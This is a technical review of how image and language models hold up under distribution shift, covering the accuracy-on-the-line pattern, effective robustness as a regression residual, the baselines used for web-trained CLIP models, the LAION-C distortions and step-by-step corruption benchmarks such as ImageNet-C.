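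The satellite result is the closest to ordinary deployment, since the test images are years newer than the training images and the score is accuracy in the worst-performing region. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data only moved the model along the line. Old and new methods fell on the same line. Other groups had reported similar trends in object detection, question answering and medical imaging.

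For some shifts, no usable line related in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under the shift. On the tissue images from the WILDS benchmark, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread. For CIFAR-10 images with plain random noise added, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of just 0.44.

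### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues offer a simple setting in which the line follows from geometry. There are two labels, +1 and −1, and the inputs with each label form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The centres of the clouds are $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, and both have spread $\sigma$. The shift moves the first centre to $\alpha\mu + \beta_0\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, moves the second to the opposite point, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ assigns a label by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. Its accuracy before the shift is

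$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doing the same calculation with the shifted clouds and then applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit, to both accuracies gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta_0}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

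In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is small, of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Every linear classifier therefore lies close to a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, the values that Miller and colleagues simulated, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%.

The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to the models. If someone picks the shifted data because particular models fail on them, as with ImageNet-A, $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are no longer independent. They are also no longer independent if a model has already trained on data that resemble the shifted data. The linear trend also fails when the shift changes the shape of the clouds, for example by adding equal noise in every direction to data that vary much more in some directions than in others.

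Miller and colleagues checked this last prediction on CIFAR-10. When they gave the added noise the same pattern of variation as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is decent support for the theory, which otherwise covers only linear classifiers and two equally common labels. The theory doesn't explain why fog, which also changes an image's statistics, preserves the linear trend.

### The same model during fine-tuning

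Developers often pretrain a model on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on the task at hand. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined, even while accuracy on both test sets was still increasing. Models that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

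Models kept more of their advantage on some tests than on others. One large model ended exactly as robust as the line predicted on ImageNetV2 but kept some of its advantage on ObjectNet and the renditions. Robustness to one shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another, even in the same model.

At their peak, these models had learned something different from the other models. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every model in the comparison group, but the best pretrained model classified 10% of those images correctly. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the advantage until the end of training, and none worked. Continuing to show one model its pretraining images during fine-tuning preserved its accuracy on the pretraining task (63% on ImageNet, compared with 39% without those images), but the model retained no more effective robustness.

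A developer who maximised effective robustness would stop training at its peak and release a model that is less accurate on both in-distribution and shifted data. The measure is useful for finding models that behave unusually, but it is a poor target for training. Pretraining also makes it unclear which data count as in-distribution, so part of the advantage of pretrained models may come from how researchers define the term.

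### Shifts without a line

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) tested how general the pattern is by fine-tuning over 31,000 networks of nine architectures on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. On only some of the pairs did accuracy on the shifted data rise with in-distribution accuracy in a clear linear trend. On others, models with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy, usually close to 100%, differed widely on the shifted data. On a third group, every model failed under the shift, regardless of its in-distribution accuracy, and on a fourth, the two accuracies showed no clear relationship.

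However, the study never found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell systematically as in-distribution accuracy rose. More accurate models were sometimes no better under shift, but in-distribution accuracy was still the best single predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that raising in-distribution accuracy remains a good strategy. A loose tendency is enough to guide the choice of a model, but effective robustness needs a baseline that predicts each model's score closely enough for deviations from it to be meaningful.

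*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under shifts of gradually increasing strength. It found that larger models were more robust and attributed part of the effect to their higher in-distribution accuracy. But ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, even though ConvNeXt had higher in-distribution accuracy.

### When the line reverses

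In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify a combination of causes that can make a line slope downward: wrong labels in the training data, models that fit those labels perfectly, and features that have little to do with the task. These features may be noise, or they may be spurious, meaning they predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour partly predicted the label (whether the digit was below 5). Some training labels were flipped at random, and small networks were trained until their training error reached zero. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Higher in-distribution accuracy went with higher accuracy on this test when few labels were flipped, and with lower accuracy when many were.

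A repeat of the test on satellite images used over 400 models and a dataset in which the region of the world partly predicted the object type. When each label had a 0.5 probability of being corrupted and the models fitted all the labels, the line sloped downward. It sloped upward when the labels were clean, so spurious features alone were not enough to reverse it. It also sloped upward, though less clearly, when the labels were noisy but early stopping or a smaller network kept the models from fitting all of them.

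A model can fit a wrong label only by memorising something irrelevant about that example. Each memorised detail puts a little weight on a feature that shouldn't matter. These weights do small harm on ordinary data, but a shift that pushes many irrelevant features in an unlucky direction can add up to a large error. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove that an input classified correctly before the shift becomes an error after it with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

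$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(m g - C/k)^2}{2 s^2 M^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest weights on them. The shift pushes against the classifier by $g$ on average, with random variation $s$. $C$ is the classifier's largest margin, where the margin is how far an input is on the correct side of the decision boundary. The bound applies when $C$ is no larger than $mgk$, so that the combined push can overcome the margin. With $m = M = s = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, using 30 irrelevant features guarantees an error rate of at least 34% on such inputs, and using 100 guarantees more than 99.9%.

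More data doesn't solve the problem, because if the rate of wrong labels stays constant, a larger dataset contains more of them for the model to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that extra data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

Corrupting each label with 50% probability adds far more noise than a developer would normally tolerate. Stopping training early was also enough to avoid the reversal. Wenzel and colleagues found no falling line in the 172 pairs they examined. The reversal is possible, but the evidence for it comes from datasets that researchers altered to produce it.

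### Whether the benchmarks could show a reversal

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding no sign of a fault on ordinary benchmarks is weaker evidence against it if those benchmarks couldn't have revealed it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with a model that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and learns to call any animal on grass a cow. If the shifted photographs come from another country but still show cows on grass, this shortcut keeps working. Models that rely on it more score better on both the original and shifted test sets, so plotting one score against the other gives a rising line. Only photographs that break the link between animal and background, such as cows on sand, would reveal the fault.

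According to Salaudeen and colleagues, many popular benchmarks lack shifts of this harmful kind, and the rising line is an artifact of that omission. Whether a benchmark should include them depends on its purpose. A forecast of average accuracy should use typical shifts. If most deployments resemble the other-country photographs, a test made of cows on sand would underestimate everyday performance. A safety check on a medical or driving system should include the shifts that would make a shortcut fail, even if they are rare.

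A second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), finds reversals inside existing test sets. A shifted test set mixes many kinds of example, so the average score can rise while the score on some kinds falls. Suppose a shifted set has two equal halves. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy scores 70% on the first half and 60% on the second, while a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy scores 90% and 50%. The second model looks better under shift because it averages 70% rather than 65%, but it is 10 points less accurate on the second half.

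Salaudeen and colleagues wrote a search method, OODSelect, that looks for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They report finding such subsets in widely used benchmarks, sometimes containing more than half of the shifted examples. A search through thousands of images would find some of these by chance, so a subset is convincing only if the pattern also holds for models that were not used to select it. The subsets were also semantically coherent, meaning that their images had recognisable content in common, which is harder to explain by chance.

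If the finding holds up, it would explain why Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling line, since they too compared averages over whole test sets. Their advice to maximise in-distribution accuracy would still be sound for average performance, but it could be bad advice for a hospital whose patients mostly resemble the failing subset.

Spurious features can curve the relation as well as reverse it. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracy on different subpopulations of the same data and found that the points formed a moon-shaped curve when a spurious correlation was present. A straight line fitted to such a curve leaves positive residuals in some ranges of accuracy and negative ones in others, so a model could gain or lose effective robustness just by becoming more accurate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for estimating accuracy without labels also fail on this kind of data.

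### When the residual repeats the raw score

Effective robustness is a residual, the part of a score that a fitted line leaves unexplained. This has a consequence that holds whatever the data are about. Write a model's out-of-distribution score as $y = \hat{y} + e$, where $\hat{y}$ is the line's prediction and $e$ is the residual. In the models used for an ordinary least-squares fit, $e$ and $\hat{y}$ are uncorrelated, so the covariance of $e$ with $y$ equals the variance of $e$. That variance is $(1 - R^2)$ times the variance of $y$. Therefore

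$$\operatorname{Corr}(e, y) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(e)\operatorname{Var}(y)}} = \sqrt{1 - R^2}.$$

When the linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.95, the correlation between effective robustness and out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.22, so effective robustness provides mostly new information. When $R^2$ is 0.25, the correlation is 0.87, and ranking models by either measure gives nearly the same order. If the fitted line is flat, it predicts the same accuracy for every model, and effective robustness equals out-of-distribution accuracy minus a constant.

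By this formula, the correlation is about 0.06 for Miller and colleagues' ImageNetV2 fit, 0.68 for wildlife models trained from scratch and 0.75 for CIFAR-10 with plain noise. The line was used only to control for in-distribution accuracy, and it hardly does so on the wildlife and CIFAR-10 shifts. These correlations apply to the fitted models on the transformed scale. Converting back to percentage points, or scoring a model from outside the fit, changes them somewhat.

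Researchers who study ageing met the same difficulty earlier. They call people cognitively resilient if their memory is better than the state of their brain would predict, and many measure this by the residual from a regression. Elman, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience*, tested the practice on 839 people, some healthy and some with memory impairment or dementia. Memory correlated at 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, which is a strong relation for such data. Yet the residual still correlated at 0.83 with memory itself, as the formula implies. If "resilience" predicts later decline, that may just be because people with better memories decline more slowly. *Measuring Resilience and Resistance in Aging and Alzheimer Disease Using Residual Methods* adds that a residual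 contains everything the regression left out, and changes with the choice of brain measure. Elman and colleagues advise against residual scores and recommend testing directly whether a suspected protective factor weakens the link between brain damage and memory.

That advice translates readily to classifiers. To find out whether a training method makes models robust, a researcher could fit

$$\operatorname{logit}(y) = b + w\operatorname{logit}(x) + c\,z + d\,z\operatorname{logit}(x),$$

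where $z$ is 1 for models trained with the method and 0 for the others. The coefficients $c$ and $d$ show whether the method moves the line or tilts it, and they come with standard errors. This requires a good number of treated models over a range of accuracies, so it can assess a method but not a single deployed model.

When the line fits tightly, the residuals are small enough for sampling error to matter. One of the video test sets has 1,109 images. A model that scores 70% on it has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.7 points, which is more than the 2.4-point effective robustness that Taori and colleagues report for EfficientNet-L2 on the worst-frame version of that test. All the models were tested on the same images, so some of the error cancels in the comparison with the line, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence.

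The result also depends on the range of the comparison models and on how effective robustness is defined. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of image transformers, defines it as out-of-distribution accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy. In the invented example, model A keeps 87.5% of its accuracy and model B keeps 88.9%, so B is more robust by this ratio, although A is more robust by distance from the line.

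The same conflict appeared in the study's own data. Robustness measured by ratio rose with the maturity of the checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), with a correlation of +0.978, but the correlation was −0.562 when robustness was measured as distance from a line fitted to all 24 models in the study. Later checkpoints were more accurate on shifted data, but they improved less than the line predicted from their gains on in-distribution data. The 24 models' in-distribution accuracy ranged only from 82.5% to 89.3%, which is too narrow to estimate the slope reliably, so the paper uses the distance measure as a check on the ratio rather than a replacement for it.

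## Models whose training data blur the baseline

Effective robustness depends on a prediction from in-distribution accuracy, so someone has to decide which data count as in-distribution. The choice is easy for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, because its in-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on ImageNet's held-out test set.

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no such test set. It learned to match images to captions from 400 million image-caption pairs. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the category whose caption CLIP scores as the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

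A random sample of CLIP's training data would consist of captioned web images without category labels, so it could not directly supply an in-distribution accuracy. Web data also contain a little of almost everything. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes such training data as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_j \alpha_j P_j,$$

where each $P_j$ is one source and $\alpha_j$ is its share. If one image in a thousand is a sketch, a model trained on 400 million images has seen 400,000 sketches. A test on sketches is then partly familiar to the model, whereas it would be almost entirely new to one trained on ImageNet photographs. When a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can't find out the shares.

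### Two test sets, opposite conclusions

Early studies of CLIP treated ImageNet as the in-distribution test set and found CLIP far more robust than ImageNet classifiers. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* how much this finding depends on the choice of test set. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust, but the ImageNet models mostly lay above when they plotted the same scores against accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

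Models tend to score lower on a test set that doesn't match their training data, so using that test set as the baseline lowers the baseline. When two groups of models are trained on different data, each group therefore looks robust if its baseline comes from the test set that matches the other group's data.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from both test sets at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the expected accuracy $\beta$ on the shifted data satisfies

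$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b.$$

The fitted line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's distance from that plane, in percentage points of accuracy. In an invented example, model C was trained on ImageNet and model D on web data. The ImageNet and web lines both have a slope of 1, with intercepts of −0.7 and −0.1 respectively. The plane has $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$.

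| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy on web images | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 45.5% | 50.1% |
| Effective robustness, ImageNet line | −8.2 | +7.4 |
| Effective robustness, web line | +7.9 | −7.4 |
| Effective robustness, plane | 0.0 | 0.0 |

### What happened to CLIP's advantage

To apply the method, Shi and colleagues needed labelled test sets, but their data had only captions. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, used the matches as labels and held out a balanced sample. They did this for YFCC and for 15 million image-caption pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images. These labels contain mistakes, but they were accurate enough for a close fit.

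The LAION comparison used 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures of the two. Many were trained on only part of the data, which gave a wide range of accuracies. The table shows how well each baseline fitted all 107 models, and the average effective robustness of the 14 LAION models in percentage points.

| Shifted test set | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both sets | LAION models, ImageNet only | LAION models, both sets |
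|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

Averaged over the four tests, the LAION models' advantage fell from 5.96 points to zero. In a parallel comparison of 103 models, the YFCC models' advantage fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. The single-test-set figures understate the original gap from the ImageNet models, because Shi and colleagues fitted each line to all the models, not just the ImageNet ones. In the LAION comparison, the ImageNet models averaged 5.05 points below the line, so the two groups were 11 points apart.

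The method itself causes some of the shrinkage. A least-squares fit makes the residuals average zero over all the models on the logit scale, and accuracy on LAION images distinguishes the groups well, so adding it will absorb much of any steady difference between them. Models left out of the fit are a better test. For this, Shi and colleagues used LAION-pretrained models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. These models' average advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, which strongly supports the plane, although on ImageNet-R 7.5 of the original 39.8 points remained.

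Classifiers trained on ImageNet, without captions, show the same effect. They beat the baseline by an average of 2.6 points on three CIFAR-like test sets when the baseline predicted performance from CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, and by 0.04 points when it also used ImageNet accuracy.

The method requires knowing every model's training data, which rules out models trained on private data. Even when the data are public, a model's training distribution can be hard to define, as with WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. LAION models averaged this way kept an average advantage of 4.7 points over the plane, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because of this ambiguity.

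### Removing the near copies

The result does not explain why web-trained models handle sketches so well. They might have seen the test images, or very similar ones, during training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but 35% of those with no close match in the training data.

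That difference could arise because common, easy sketches are also the ones most likely to have copies on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP on filtered data. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet training image was. The remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

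This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet's own test images fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score roughly 14% on the sketches. CLIP's advantage over that baseline therefore shrank from about 36 points to 31. Deleting the closest matches for all six test sets together gave a similar sketch score, 44.1%.

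Near copies helped, but they account for only about 15% of the advantage on sketches. The similarity measure relies on the internal features of another CLIP model, so any pairs that model failed to recognise as alike would have stayed in. The larger limitation is that the experiment removed only close matches, not sketches in general. A test sketch of a dog may have lost its nearest neighbours, but the model could still learn how line drawings relate to photographs from sketches of cats and horses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that they did not measure performance on a truly unseen domain. Doing so would require a classifier that finds every sketch in the training data and a decision about whether tattoos count as sketches.

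Both results can hold because they use different baselines. The expected 14% comes from the ImageNet line, which Shi and colleagues reject as a baseline for web-trained models. CLIP does much better than that line predicts, even without near copies, but it does about as well on sketches as the plane predicts from its accuracy on web images. Varied training data plausibly make a model better at many kinds of image, including sketches. Shi and colleagues count that breadth as in-distribution skill, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues count it as generalisation, but someone who needs to classify sketches gets 44.8% accuracy either way.

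Neither experiment isolates generalisation to a new domain. The plane controls for accuracy on LAION images, but some of those images are sketches. The deletion experiment controls for close matches but not for the breadth of the training data. A combined test could measure the retrained models' accuracy on held-out LAION images and check whether the models still lie on the plane.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

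Another approach is to test models on images so strange that even web data are unlikely to contain anything similar. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and is intended to replace ImageNet-C, a widely used set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Those corruptions were new to models trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li and colleagues easily found similar images when they searched LAION for the names of the corruptions. A model trained on web data may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar corruptions.

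They designed six artificial distortions, each with five levels of intensity:

- **Mosaic** divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with a patch of another photograph of similar average colour. The grid grows from 4×4 to 28×28.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments that keep the local colour.
- **Glitched** slides random regions sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
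- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14×14 grid.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 overlapping figures.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Li and colleagues set the hardest level of distortion so that either people or a standard image transformer could only guess. They applied the distortions to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 test images. Guessing among the 16 categories would be correct 6.25% of the time.

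Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence that LAION-C is out of distribution. LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C about 40, on a standard measure of the distance between image collections that uses a CLIP model's features. Models are also much less accurate on LAION-C, but this could be because the distortions destroy information, which would make the test hard even if the distortions were familiar. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one large CLIP-based model on other photographs with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contained enough information to classify them.

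They compared 58 vision models and two general-purpose multimodal models with 19 students. In a darkened laboratory, the students saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over the five levels.

| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
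| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

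The best models beat the best person by a wide margin on luminance, shapes and stickers, and roughly tied on vertical lines and glitches. People kept a small lead on mosaics. Li and colleagues see this as a reversal from a few years earlier, when people were far better than models at recognising distorted images.

The comparison deserves some caution because each student did ten blocks of 60 images, five for each distortion, so nobody saw all six distortions and the best-human average must combine different people. The students also had a time limit. The vision models in the table had trained on ImageNet photographs, so at most the distortions were new to them. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may prepare them for pictures with parts covered up. If so, that isn't the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, which also learns from hidden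 patches, scored only 12% on the shapes.

Some of the models' success probably comes from the background. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it, apparently from the scenery still visible. Relying on scenery raises the score here but would not help with an object in an unusual setting, such as a boat in a car park.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. No LAION-C scores seem to have appeared for newer multimodal models, so the table can't show how current models compare with people. *OODBench* (2026) covers GPT-4o and a Gemini model, but with different images and questions. LAION-C will lose its value if its distorted images spread across the web and enter training data.

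### When the prompt is part of the task

Training data also blur the baseline for language models. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on 16 sets of questions. They treated SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as in-distribution. They then used models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD to fit a trend between SQuAD scores and scores on the other 15 sets. Models that had no SQuAD training, or saw only a few examples in the prompt, did much better on the other sets than the trend predicted. The best model prompted with examples matched the best SQuAD scorer on those sets, although it was more than 10 points behind on SQuAD itself.

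Shi and colleagues' reasoning suggests that part of this advantage may be an artefact. SQuAD is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on it, but not in the same sense for one that never trained on it, and a lower SQuAD score reduces the out-of-distribution score expected of a model. Awadalla and colleagues also found that effective robustness fell as they increased the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024. The models may have become overspecialised, or SQuAD may have become more in-distribution for them, and the trend is consistent with both explanations.

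With an image classifier, the input is the picture and the score is whether the label is right. A language model's task also includes the wording of the prompt, the required format and the scoring rule, so Zhao writes the test distribution schematically as

$$Q_{\text{eval}} = Q_{\text{prompt}} \times Q_{\text{format}} \times Q_{\text{score}}.$$

A change in any factor is a shift, even if the questions stay the same. For example, an answer that a human judge accepts may fail under a rule that requires an exact match. A model that answers tax questions with a search tool may also start to fail when the tool returns its results in a new layout, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

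Changing the prompt can affect a model's score as much as the shift a test is meant to measure. On *OODBench*, GPT-4o with a direct prompt scored 86.7% on the images labelled in-distribution and 74.9% on one of the out-of-distribution sets, a fall of about 12 points. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for reasoning in steps, it scored 70.8% on the same in-distribution images, about 16 points lower than with the direct prompt. For Gemini, the same change of prompt lowered accuracy on one out-of-distribution set from 77.3% to 68.6% and raised it on a harder one from 57.0% to 68.9%. The gap between these two sets was about 20 points with the direct prompt and almost zero with the chain-of-thought prompt.

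### Baselines that still work

A trend fitted to one in-distribution test set fails as a baseline when the models were trained on different data. The plane extends the baseline to models whose training data is known, but most leading commercial models are trained on private mixtures. Evaluators can still report how far such a model falls from a trend, but that distance combines robustness with the effect of an unknown amount of training on data like the shifted test data.

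Retraining can still provide a reference in some cases. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for example, shows that training on the distortions would close a gap of about 30 points. Outsiders can build this kind of reference for a model whose weights are public. Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP from scratch without the test condition, but outsiders usually can't do that with a commercial model.

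A controlled before-and-after test needs no access to the training data. The tester keeps the model version, prompt, tools, scoring rule and test items fixed, and changes only the stress. Before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, a CLIP-based model scored 99.8% on clean photographs and 57% on distorted copies, so the distortion caused the fall. Since a developer can change a hosted model without notice, the tester should run both conditions at the same time. Memorised items can still raise the clean score and exaggerate the loss, a problem that new items avoid.

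A fixed accuracy requirement also remains usable, because a user who needs 75% accuracy needs it whether it comes from broad training or from practice on similar cases. But the test items must be as new to the model as the cases it will handle in use. Suppose 30% of the items were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 70% of the rest. It passes with a score of 79%, but its accuracy on new cases is only 70%.

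Human performance is also still a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on the model's training data, though the tester should report any difference in time or tools. Models can exceed it, as EVA-G did on the geometric shapes, where it scored twice as high as the best student.

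## Laboratory tests that add corruption or damage step by step

A before-and-after test measures how one amount of stress affects a model. In a dose-response test, named after trials that give a drug in increasing amounts, the tester again changes only the stress, but raises it in measured steps and records the score at each one. These scores form a performance curve with stress on the horizontal axis instead of time.

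A test at a single dose can give the wrong idea of which stress is worse. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, had five language models question simulated patients and then name the illness. Compared with cooperative patients, those who partly misunderstood their condition cost the models 5.9 points of accuracy on average, and those who completely denied it cost 10.3. Patients who occasionally contradicted themselves cost only 3.1 points, but patients who made up symptoms cost 22.4. At the moderate dose, misunderstanding looks like the bigger danger. At the extreme dose, invention does more than twice the damage of denial. (One could object that inventing symptoms isn't a larger dose of contradiction at all, but a different stress.)

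Steps with the same number, such as level 3 blur and level 3 noise, also need not be equally severe. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that nominally equal levels may affect models differently. The number of steps needed to measure a curve depends on its shape. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far CLIP's internal representation of a photograph moves under JPEG compression. Five evenly spaced compression settings captured nearly the full spread, but it took about 20 settings when they were chosen at random. A curve with a sudden drop would need more steps near the drop.

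The choice of test items also affects the measured loss in performance. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that selects questions where models' answers change as the corruption increases. These questions are useful for studying how models fail, but they will overstate the loss on ordinary images.

### An old model as the yardstick

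Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for these tests with ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions at five levels each. Some corruptions do more damage than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}(f)$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at level $s$, the corruption error is

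$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

This measure rewards a model for being accurate in general. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the rise in errors above the model's error rate on clean photographs:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})\right)}.$$

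Both scores are percentages, and AlexNet's are 100 by definition. The table compares AlexNet with ResNet-50. On clean photographs, AlexNet's error rate is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. The ResNet-50 error rates are calculated from its rounded scores.

| Corruption | AlexNet error | Rise from clean | ResNet-50 error | Rise from clean | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 48.8 | about 77% | about 53 | 83 | 107 |
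| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 17.2 | about 47% | about 23 | 77 | 132 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 13.0 | about 32% | about 8 | 57 | 62 |

ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 76.7 and a relative corruption error of 105.0, averaged over all 15 corruptions. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

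That conclusion depends on counting the loss in points. On average, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's falls from 76% to about 39%. ResNet-50 loses 37 points and AlexNet loses 35, but ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its original accuracy while AlexNet keeps 37%. Like any raw drop, the relative score penalizes accurate models, although some still score well, such as ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, at 80.1.

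The choice of baseline model as the divisor affects how much each corruption counts in the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", which is true if the aim is only to put the corruptions on a common scale. AlexNet happened to lose little to JPEG compression, so any model that loses more is penalized heavily for it. SqueezeNet, a very small network, gained about 40 points of error under JPEG compression and about 55 under impulse noise, but its relative scores are 229 and 114, so the smaller rise counts twice as much.

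AlexNet's errors on these images are a fixed baseline, whereas the fitted trend changes whenever someone adds models to the collection. One advantage of the fixed baseline is that scores published years apart remain comparable, at least for models that weren't trained on web data containing similar corruptions.

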